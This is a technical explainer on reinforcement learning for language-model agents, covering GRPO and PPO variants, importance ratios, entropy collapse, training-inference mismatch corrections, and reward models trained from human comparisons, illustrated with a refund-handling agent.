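If one of eight refund conversations ends correctly, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If seven end correctly, each success has +0.38 and the single failure has −2.65. When all eight have the same result, every advantage is zero, so the rewards from that group do not change the policy.

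Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, note that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a small bias. An alternative called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other runs from each run's reward and does not divide. When one run in eight succeeds, RLOO gives that run an advantage of +1 and each failed run −0.14.

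GRPO otherwise uses PPO's clipped objective, and it gives every token in a run the same advantage, which is crude for an agent. If the agent looks up an order correctly and then refuses a valid refund, training lowers the probability of both actions. Over many runs, lookups will do better on average than the alternatives, but the agent needs more runs to learn this than it would with a good critic or rewards for individual steps.

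DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper clip from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. An action with probability 0.032 can then rise to 0.041 in one batch, and escalation could reach 0.5 in 12 batches instead of 16. The higher clip also applies to likely actions, but it makes less difference to them, because a probability of 0.9 can never rise by more than a factor of 1.11.

### Ratios for tokens, turns and sequences

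For a language-model agent, the importance ratio can refer to one token, one complete turn or the whole sequence of turns. A turn's ratio is the product of its token ratios. Some methods use the geometric mean of the token ratios instead, so that a ratio does not become extreme just because the turn is long. The table compares two changes to a 40-token turn under each definition.

| Change to the turn | Token ratios | Product for the turn | Geometric mean for the turn |
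|---|---|---|---|
| Every token becomes 1 percent more likely | 1.01 each | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| One token becomes three times as likely | 3 for one token, 1 for the rest | 3 | 1.03 |

If the turn has a positive advantage and the upper clipping limit is 1.2, token-level clipping has no effect after the first change and removes one token's gradient after the second. Clipping the product removes the whole turn's gradient in both cases. Clipping the geometric mean has no effect in either case unless the clipping range is much narrower.

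GSPO, a sequence-level method from 2025, takes the geometric mean of the token probability ratios over the whole trajectory and clips it to a narrow range, from 1 − 0.0003 to 1 + 0.0004. Petrenko and colleagues calculate that this limit is tighter than DAPO's limit on a single token for trajectories shorter than about 600 tokens, and looser for longer ones. Over 6,000 tokens, the probability of the full text could rise 11-fold before clipping began.

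In theory, a token ratio leaves out part of the correction. It adjusts the probability of the next token given the text before it, but the old policy wrote that text, and the new policy might have written something else. Ren and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy. Under the same limit on KL divergence, this bound is weaker for token ratios than for complete turns, by a penalty that grows with the length of the turn. The result covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish how much the difference matters in practice.

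*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The method treats each turn as one action for the critic, the advantage and the probability ratio. A turn's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. The table gives the average rewards.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
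| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Most of the benefit on WebShop came from having a critic at all, since PPO trained where GRPO crashed, and moving from token-level to turn-level PPO added only 0.01 to 0.03. On Sokoban the turn-level version was clearly better. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratio, because Turn-PPO also changes how the critic assigns credit, for example by allowing a discount per turn. A factor of 0.95 per turn still leaves 77 percent of the credit after five turns, but the same factor per token would leave almost nothing after a few hundred tokens. The researchers found that token-level PPO needed γ and λ to stay at 1.

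Ren and colleagues isolated the effect of the ratio by training two versions of their method, MPO, that differed only in whether they used token or complete-turn ratios. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, complete-turn ratios raised the success rate from 45.7 to 48.1 percent on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus and from 36.4 to 39.5 percent on GAIA, a test for general assistants. A 30-billion-parameter model gained about 2 points on each. Complete-turn ratios did better on every measure, but the differences are small, and repeated training runs would make them more convincing. Sequence ratios brought no consistent benefit, as GSPO scored below GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus at both model sizes and above it on GAIA.

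Token ratios can also make training unstable. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) examined a failed run that used token-level PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search. Most of the tokens with extreme ratios were angle brackets and other formatting marks. From about step 250, the model increasingly broke the required format, its tool calls stopped working, and the gradient grew until performance collapsed. Replacing the token ratios with their geometric mean over each turn cut the size of the gradient by several orders of magnitude. These turn ratios also led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than sequence ratios in otherwise identical runs.

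Turn ratios did not prevent sharp drops in performance, so the researchers added a second measure. It computes the gradient that the clipped tokens would have contributed and, if the size of that gradient exceeds 1, divides the whole update by that size. This reduces the effect of a batch that no longer matches the current policy. PPO with both measures averaged 53.9 percent accuracy on five medical question sets, compared with 51.6 percent for GSPO. GRPO with ordinary token ratios and only the second measure averaged 55.3 percent. Turn ratios therefore help PPO in these experiments, but they are not necessary for stable training.

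The choice of ratio also does not determine how much each token should count in the update. Most of an agent's tokens are reasoning, so reasoning dominates the update if every token counts equally. He et al. reduced the weight of reasoning tokens and gave extra weight to action tokens where a frozen reference model was uncertain. With PPO, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct purchases on WebShop from 22.7 to 36.7 percent. On small Sudoku puzzles, a 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 16.2 to 81.4 percent. Training on WebShop collapsed when reasoning tokens were removed from the update entirely, so the model still needed some training on its reasoning.

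### Entropy collapse

Training a policy on its own successes usually lowers its entropy. In entropy collapse, entropy falls so fast that the agent settles on actions that were already likely without trying the alternatives enough. Typically, the agent succeeds more often on its first attempt (pass@1), while the share of tasks it can solve in at least one of many attempts (pass@k, where k is the number of attempts) levels off or falls.

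The cause is a correlation between advantages and probabilities. Petrenko and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the change in entropy after a policy-gradient step. If changing one action's log-probability does not affect the others, it is

ΔH ∝ −E[A(s, a) × L(s, a) × π(a|s)]

where L(s, a) is the action's log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability. Rewarding an action that is already likely concentrates the distribution, and rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. Penalties have the opposite effects.

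In the refund example, L is +0.51 for looking up, −0.49 for refunding, −1.49 for refusing and −2.49 for escalating, so only the lookup is more likely than average. Each action's advantage has the same sign as its L, so all four terms lower the entropy. One rewarded escalation would raise the entropy from 0.95 to 1.21, and one rewarded lookup would lower it to 0.77, but the agent samples about 20 lookups for every escalation.

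Some loss of entropy is a normal result of learning. It does harm when a better action becomes too rare to sample. Suppose the shop improves its support team, and escalating becomes the best choice. If the agent escalates with probability 0.032, 23 percent of GRPO groups of eight runs contain at least one escalation. If training has pushed the probability down to 0.001, fewer than 1 percent of groups contain one, and the agent has almost no chance to discover the improvement.

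Entropy falls faster when training takes several steps on each batch. Petrenko and colleagues found that RLOO, which draws new trajectories for every update, keeps more entropy than PPO-based methods in most settings. RLOO can still lose a lot of entropy when the starting model gives the successful actions high probabilities, because advantages and log-probabilities are strongly correlated from the beginning.

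Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between entropy, H, and performance on test tasks, R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When the entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its predicted ceiling of b − a. Suppose a search agent's average entropy per token falls from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The remaining possible gain, a × (exp(H) − 1), falls from 0.207a to 0.073a. By this formula, the agent has achieved about 65 percent of the improvement that was possible at the start, and more training of the same kind can add only about half as much as it has already gained.

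The relation describes runs in which nobody intervened to preserve entropy. It does not prove that low entropy causes performance to level off, since both could result from the agent having learned all it can from the training tasks. Petrenko and colleagues compared several algorithms and found that total entropy over training predicted accuracy better than final entropy did. Runs whose entropy fell early did worse, while a fall in the last few steps made little difference. This fits the idea that early exploration matters, although the algorithms also differed in other ways.

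Other agent experiments show that low entropy can be harmless. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the larger model's entropy fell sharply under PPO while its success rate kept improving. When trained with MPO, their smaller model also had low entropy, yet it solved 75.9 percent of BrowseComp-Plus tasks with 32 attempts at each, 3.6 points more than the better of PPO and GRPO. Pass@k measures useful variety more directly than token entropy, which also counts differences in wording.

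Not every crash comes from entropy collapse. In the Turn-PPO experiments, Li and colleagues first suspected it and removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, but training still crashed. Removing the KL penalty did not help, and using more varied tasks in each batch only delayed the crash. They attribute the failures to noisy advantage estimates and to giving every turn the same credit. But their evidence against entropy collapse is indirect, because they tracked the spread of rewards rather than the policy's entropy.

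### Why rewarded policies become overconfident

A policy with very low entropy gives its chosen action a probability near 1, whether or not that action is almost certain to be correct. Suppose a model has to label refund claims as genuine or false, and 70 percent of claims that look a certain way are genuine. Let p be the probability it gives to "genuine". In ordinary text-prediction training, the average loss is

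−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, so the training favours probabilities that match the true frequencies. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for each correct label, the average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

When 70 percent of claims of a certain kind are genuine, the best policy labels every claim of that kind as genuine, so its probability p of giving that label is 1. The best p is also 1 for claims that are genuine in 95 percent of cases, so after enough training the probabilities no longer distinguish the two kinds of claim.

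The model is then miscalibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often it is right. This matters to a shop that sends a claim to a person whenever the model's probability is below 0.8. Before reinforcement learning, the rule would catch the doubtful claims, and afterwards it might catch none. The policy has not become worse at labelling. Preserving some entropy would not be enough to restore calibration, because the model would also have to be more uncertain about the doubtful claims than about the others. A reward that scored the model's stated probabilities against the outcomes would favour accurate ones.

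### Remedies for entropy collapse

DAPO's higher upper clip, an early remedy, lets unlikely actions gain probability faster without letting bad ones lose it faster. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, it kept entropy stable during training. GSPO's range is also asymmetric and has a similar effect. How well either method works also depends on how precisely the software computes the ratio.

Many training systems store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but keeps few digits. Between −2 and −4, it can store only multiples of 1/64. Rounding up and rounding down are about equally common, but the ratio is the exponential of a difference in log-probabilities, so upward errors have a slightly larger effect and the computed ratio is too high on average. As a result, good actions reach the upper clip too early and bad actions reach the lower clip too late.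 Petrenko and colleagues show that this has the opposite effect to DAPO's asymmetry and lowers entropy. They fix it by keeping the model's outputs in full precision wherever the software computes a ratio. Some systems need another ratio to correct for differences between the engines that sample and train the model.

The researchers also developed two methods that control entropy directly. REPO adjusts the advantages, which can weaken their correlation with the log-probabilities, and ADAPO adjusts the upper and lower clipping limits. Both methods measure the policy's entropy during training and change the strength of the correction to keep the entropy near a target.

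The main agent test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks in simulated everyday apps. With Qwen3-8B, algorithms that lost their entropy early did much worse there than those that kept it steady. Petrenko and colleagues report best scores of 79 percent on the normal test set and 71 percent on a harder one, which they describe as the state of the art at the time. They credit these scores to the numerical fixes alone, so the scores are not evidence for REPO or ADAPO. Those two methods gave the best results when training reused older trajectories, closing the gap to training on fresh ones. The resulting models could still learn when the researchers moved them to a new environment.

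## Why the sampling system and the training system compute different probabilities

The policy-gradient formula assumes that the actions in a batch came from the same policy that the software is updating. In practice, an inference engine (the sampler) generates the text, and a separate training engine (the trainer) computes the gradients. Generation can take about 80 percent of each training step, according to an analysis cited in *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), so developers use an engine built for fast generation.

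Even with identical weights, the sampling and training engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This training-inference mismatch makes the sampled data off-policy, meaning it comes from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

### Where the differences come from

Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format cannot store 2.5. Formats with more bits have the same problem on a smaller scale. The next number above 1 is about 1.008 in bfloat16 (BF16) and about 1.001 in FP16, an older 16-bit format with a smaller range. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found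 that FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. Many developers instead reduce the sampler's precision by quantising it, which means storing its numbers in 8 or even 4 bits to save time and memory.

The engines also use different kernels, the programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Even a single kernel can divide its work differently when the batch size changes, which changes the order of additions. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines' probabilities for the tokens in one sentence written by Qwen3-8B. The probabilities matched closely for most tokens, but where the sampler chose "that", the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break.

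The two systems' probabilities differ more for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts process the token, and the logits may then change a lot. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies routing differences between the two systems as a major cause of the most extreme gaps.

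Stale weights are a separate cause of the difference. Some agent tasks finish in minutes and others take hours, so waiting for the slowest would leave hardware idle. Asynchronous systems let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer updates its own copy.

Errors can also enter when the sampler passes its output to the trainer. With top-p set to 0.95, the refund agent looks up the order with probability 0.665 and never escalates. If the sampler reports the untruncated probability of 0.644, the trainer computes the same number and finds no mismatch, although the sampler drew the action from a different policy. The sampler therefore has to report the distribution it drew from, as Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) explain in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

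Retokenisation causes a similar error. Agent software may save a turn as text and convert it back to tokens later. The model may have written "refund" as two tokens, "ref" and "und", while the conversion returns a single token. The trainer then computes the probability of a token that the sampler never drew. Passing the original token IDs to the trainer prevents this.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical runs

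Temperature zero removes the randomness of the draw, but the logits can still change from run to run. An inference engine processes many customers' requests together, and a change in the batch size can make the kernels add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Some kernels give varying results even for identical inputs, because their parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order.

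Rounding differences rarely matter when one token's logit is far above the others. But if the logit for a lookup exceeds the logit for a refund by only 0.001, rounding can reverse their order. Every later token depends on that choice, so two runs with the same prompt can end in different actions. Batch-invariant kernels remove this cause of variation by keeping the order of additions fixed, but they are slower.

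### Policy lag and numerical discrepancy

Stale weights and numerical differences both change the ratio between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities. Li, Zhou and Lan separate them with a third probability, which the trainer computes using the sampler's old weights:

log(p_now / q) = log(p_now / p_old) + log(p_old / q)

Here q is the sampler's probability for a token, p_old is the trainer's probability at the sampler's weights, and p_now is the trainer's probability at its current weights. The first term on the right is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy.

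For example, the sampler might give escalation a probability of 0.030, while the trainer gives it 0.032 at the same weights and 0.040 after several updates. The numerical discrepancy is log(0.032/0.030), or 0.065 nats, and the policy lag is log(0.040/0.032), or 0.223 nats. Their sum is 0.288 nats. A nat is the unit for differences between natural logarithms.

When Li, Zhou and Lan trained with an 8-bit sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed nearly constant at about 0.02 nats per token. The policy lag grew about a hundredfold when the sampler kept its original weights. Their models were dense, with no separate experts. Qiu and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model, and its mismatch grew even though the sampler received new weights at every step.

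### How small gaps add up

In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token for an unmodified BF16 engine. This is a sampled estimate of the KL divergence, the average of log q − log p. For a single token, a difference of 0.0008 nats corresponds to a probability ratio q/p of 1.0008.

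Per-token log-ratios add up over a response. At this rate, the expected log-ratio is 0.016 nats for a 20-token tool call, a difference of about 1.6 percent in probability, and 8 nats for a 10,000-token response. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, the sampler would typically give the longer response about 3,000 times the probability that the trainer does. The measurement comes from one setup, in which a teacher model scored each token, so other models and engines will have different averages.

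The ratio p/q still averages 1 over responses drawn from the sampler. If it is about 1/3,000 for a typical response, it must be very large for a few rare ones. Weighting whole responses by this ratio would therefore make the gradient very noisy.

### How a small mismatch can ruin training

Marek and Ryabinin consider a task in which every response gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is zero if the two engines compute the same probabilities. Otherwise, the average update to each action's logit is proportional to q − p. The numbers below illustrate this for the refund agent.

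| Action | Sampler, q | Trainer, p | Average change in logit (step size 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Issue the refund | 0.25 | 0.24 | +0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Escalate to a person | 0.04 | 0.03 | +0.01 |

Training moves the trainer towards the sampler, although no action earned more than another. The system then copies the new weights to the sampler, where the same rounding error shifts the probabilities again. The trainer keeps following a target that moves with it. For general rewards, the average update for one token is

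E_q[R s] = E_q[R] × E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

where R is the reward or advantage and s is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the token. The first term is this drift, and the second contains the information about which tokens led to better results. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but does not remove it. The expected advantage is still positive after a promising start to a response and negative after a mistake.

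*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* uses a sampler that exactly reproduces the trainer's probabilities to test whether mismatch alone can make training fail. With an ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26. With the exact sampler, the reward reached 0.75. The PPO clip did not prevent a similar collapse in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the usual implementation, the clip compares two versions of the trainer's policy and does not use the sampler's probabilities.

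Higher precision can prevent some of these failures. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve some of the time. In BF16, accuracy with GRPO peaked at 73 or 84 percent, depending on the training software, and then collapsed. With FP16 for both sampling and training, accuracy reached nearly 100 percent. However, FP16 does not fix the mismatch caused by stale weights, and developers who quantise the sampler for speed lose the extra precision.

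### Three corrections

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by min(p/q, C), where the cap C is often 2. With C = 2, an escalation with p = 0.040 and q = 0.030 has its gradient multiplied by 1.33, while a token with a ratio of 10 has its gradient multiplied by only 2. The cap limits the noise from rare tokens but leaves some of the drift uncorrected. Qiu and colleagues found that this correction kept accuracy close to that of BF16 training in an 8-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit sampler, while accuracy dropped noticeably without it.

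A fixed cap on p/q, the ratio of the trainer's probability for a token to the sampler's, mostly affects unlikely tokens. If the trainer's odds for a token are four times the sampler's, the ratio is 1.3 when p is 0.9 but 3.7 when p is 0.1. Yu, Zhao and colleagues therefore use a tighter cap for likely tokens. This tighter cap gave the best average score on five maths benchmarks for each of the three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

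Score centring subtracts the sampler's average of s from each token's gradient, which removes the drift. In the table above, it would subtract −0.02, +0.01, 0 and +0.01, leaving an average update of zero. The sampler has to provide its probabilities for the most likely tokens (128 in the experiments), and the trainer's probabilities are used for the rest. Marek and Ryabinin tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model with a severely quantised sampler. Training accuracy reached 30 percent with score centring, 12 percent with truncated importance sampling and less than 5 percent with every other method. With a milder 8-bit sampler and no correction, it reached 58 percent, so reducing the quantisation helped more than correcting for it.

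Resynchronisation copies the trainer's current weights to the sampler, which resets the policy lag to zero but leaves the numerical discrepancy. Li, Zhou and Lan resynchronise when the effective sample size falls below half the batch size. As a fraction of the batch size, it is 1 divided by the average of (p_now / p_old)². If 90 percent of tokens have a ratio of 0.5 and 10 percent have a ratio of 5.5, the effective sample size is 31 percent, so the weighted batch is roughly as informative as a fresh batch 31 percent as large.

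The method combines this rule with score centring for the numerical discrepancy and a clipped ratio for the policy lag. On Qwen3-1.7B with stale sampling, the combination reached 51.9 percent accuracy, compared with 57.6 percent for on-policy training. Without resynchronisation, two of three runs ended below the untrained model's accuracy. The combined method took 113 seconds per step, while on-policy training took 50 seconds, including 1.2 seconds to copy the weights. In this small test, copying the weights at every step was therefore faster and more accurate. Stale sampling makes sense only when it saves more time waiting for slow responses than the correction adds.

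### A test with quantised and stale samplers

In October 2026, Li, Zhou and Lan reported a comparison of these corrections on Qwen3-0.6B. The task was Countdown, where the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They ran each configuration three times for 40 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem. The quantised sampler used 8-bit numbers. The stale sampler was set to receive new weights only after 64 steps, so it kept its original weights throughout.

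The untrained model solved 8.2 percent of the test problems, and on-policy training raised this to 46.5 percent. The table gives the accuracy after training with each kind of mismatch.

| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Importance sampling with centring | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

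Score centring fully corrected for the effect of quantisation, where the error was nearly constant. The sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities for a long response still differed by 8.9 nats in total, but the remaining bias was no larger than ordinary gradient noise. A large total gap therefore does not by itself make an update wrong.

Score centring did much worse with stale weights. For example, if training has cut the probability of a bad refusal from 0.09 to 0.01, a sampler still using the old weights produces it in 9 percent of runs. Score centring alone keeps pushing the probability down at nearly full strength. Importance sampling multiplies each of these updates by about 0.11, because the current policy is only one-ninth as likely to produce the refusal. Combining the two methods helped, but accuracy still ended 14.5 points below on-policy training.

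The exact percentages probably do not apply to large agents. The test set had only 64 problems, so a difference of one or two points means little. Responses had at most 377 tokens, far fewer than many agent trajectories, and errors in earlier tokens can accumulate more in longer texts. Token-level corrections do not fix the resulting change in which partial texts the trainer receives.

The ranking also changed with model size. On Qwen3-8B with a stale sampler, score centring reached 51.4 percent and importance sampling with centring reached 51.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for on-policy training. Score centring no longer had a large disadvantage in accuracy, although its policy still moved much further from the on-policy one. These were single runs. The distinction between a fixed numerical error and a growing policy lag is probably more useful than the ranking, but it is less clear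 for mixture-of-experts models, whose numerical errors can grow during training.

### Training on stale responses without importance ratios

A different objective can tolerate much older weights. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) give each response a target for its log-ratio, instead of pushing its probability up or down without a fixed end point:

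β log(p_now / q) = R − V, where V = β log(average of exp(R/β) over the group)

If β = 1 and half the responses in a group earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, V is 0.62. The target probability is then 1.46 times the sampler's for a successful response and 0.54 times for a failed one. The loss is the squared distance from the target, so a failed response stops changing the policy once its probability has fallen to the target.

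The method trained a coding model at lags of up to about 400 gradient steps and matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, using about a third as many generated responses. It also beat GRPO with importance sampling on three sets of competition maths problems. The maths scores are averages of the best score from each of three runs, so they do not show whether the models stayed at that level.

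## How a preference model is trained from comparisons

When no program can supply the reward, a model trained on people's comparisons supplies it. Each record in the training data contains a state, two behaviours that could follow it, and a label showing which one a rater preferred. For the refund agent, a record might contain the customer's message, a reply that looks up the order, a reply that refuses, and the rater's choice of the lookup.

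Raters compare behaviours instead of giving each one a mark out of ten because different raters use such scales differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

### Collecting comparisons

For language models, most of the candidates come from the models themselves. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the people who wrote the original posts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. An earlier preference model had picked some of those replies, usually from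 16 candidates, and others came from policies that the researchers updated about once a week. A preference model is most reliable on behaviours that resemble its training data, so developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

Raters usually see the conversation or document and the candidates together. They receive varying amounts of guidance. Bai and colleagues largely left raters to decide what "helpful" meant, while Stiennon and colleagues gave theirs detailed instructions and regular feedback.

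Some pairs have no clear winner. Christiano and colleagues let raters declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. They counted a tie as half a win for each side and discarded the pairs that raters couldn't judge. Bai and colleagues asked raters how strong their preference was, dropped the comparisons at the weakest level and weighted the rest equally. Dropping near-ties makes the labels cleaner, but the model gets no examples of two replies that are about equally good.

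### From a language model to a score

A reward model is normally a language model with a different last layer. At each token, the network computes a vector called the hidden state, which a language model's last layer converts into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace that layer with a linear head, which multiplies the numbers in the vector by learned weights and adds the results to get a single score. They usually apply the head to the hidden state of the last token, because that state can reflect the whole text.

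Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that could already summarise and gave the new head random weights. Lambert notes in the *Reward Modeling* chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that developers usually train preference models for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The labels say which behaviour won, but the network outputs a separate score for each. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. If behaviours i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a judge prefers i is

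P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose the reward model gives the lookup a score of 1, the immediate refund −1, the refusal 0 and the escalation 2. The table shows the probability that a judge prefers the row's action to the column's.

| Action (score) | Look up | Issue refund | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order (1) | – | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
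| Issue the refund (−1) | 0.12 | – | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Refuse (0) | 0.27 | 0.73 | – | 0.12 |
| Escalate to a person (2) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.88 | – |

These scores reflect the preferences of the raters, who in this example dislike giving a refund before anyone has checked the order. They differ from the policy's logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and from the action values in the first section, where an immediate refund had a much higher value than a refusal.

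Training adjusts the network so that the observed choices become more probable. Let μ be the label, which is 1 if the rater chose i, 0 if the rater chose j and 0.5 for a tie. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

If the rater chose the lookup over the refusal, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose the refusal, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The gradient of the loss is P − μ with respect to rᵢ and μ − P with respect to rⱼ. When the rater chooses the lookup, a gradient descent step of size 1 directly on the scores raises the lookup from 1 to 1.27 and lowers the refusal from 0 to −0.27. The model's probability for that choice then rises from 0.73 to 0.82. A choice of the refusal would move each score by 0.73 in the other direction, a larger change because the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.27. A tie would bring the two scores closer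 together.

If 73 of 100 raters choose the lookup, their 73 upward pushes of 0.27 balance the other raters' 27 downward pushes of 0.73. The difference between the scores therefore settles at the logarithm of the odds, which is about 1 here. If every rater chose the lookup, no finite difference would be large enough, so the difference would keep growing until training stopped.

Adding the same number to every score does not change the predicted probabilities, the loss or the gradient. With scores of 101 and 100, for example, the lookup still beats the refusal with probability 0.73. The scores have no absolute zero, so the refusal's score of 0 does not mean that raters find it acceptable or neutral. When every comparison is between replies to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does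 not show that the first reply is better.

Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with replies written by their raters. The differences between scores have a fixed meaning, so doubling all the scores would raise the lookup's probability of beating the refusal from 0.73 to 0.88. A difference of one point equals about 174 points in the Elo system that ranks chess players.

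### Clips of robots and games

Christiano and colleagues applied this model to deep reinforcement learning before anyone used it to train large language models. Their agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari games without access to the true reward. People compared pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The reward network trained on these choices while the policy learned from the network's predicted rewards and people continued to compare clips of the policy's behaviour.

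The network gives a reward to each step, and the score of a clip is the sum of its step rewards:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

A rater gives one judgement per pair and does not say which moment decided it, so the network has to find step rewards that fit many comparisons at once. Adding a constant to every step's reward cancels out when both clips have the same number of steps. It would not cancel between episodes of different lengths, and a positive constant would reward the agent for keeping the episode going. The researchers removed variable-length episodes from their tasks, mainly because how an episode ends can reveal the task.

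"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted probability then stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss from one mistaken answer is at most about 3. Without this assumption, a single mistake on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss.

The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs to get the agent's reward. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, they drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough measure of how informative a pair was, and on some tasks random pairs worked better.

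On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater whose choices always followed the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained with that reward directly. The researchers suggest that the learned reward helped by giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to success later.

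The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most of them, but the Qbert agent never beat the first level. On the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than the usual training on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Raters needed 3 to 5 seconds per pair, so a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

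The method also taught behaviours that had no reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. The researchers gave the feedback for these new behaviours themselves. On the standard tasks, each result with human raters comes from a single run, while the Atari results with a simulated rater come from three. The robotics results are therefore better evidence that the method can work than of how reliably it works.

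Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. On Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The comparisons covered only its early behaviour, which did not include the situations the reward network needed to learn the rest of the task.

### Summaries, instructions and conversations

With language models, raters compare complete texts and the reward model gives each text one score. Three early studies established the method.

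| Study | What raters compared | Amount of data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries of a Reddit post | 64,832 comparisons | Raters with researchers: 77%; researchers with each other: 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Four to nine replies to a prompt | 33,000 prompts | Raters with each other: 73%; new raters with each other: 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Two replies in a conversation | 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmlessness | Raters with researchers: 63% |

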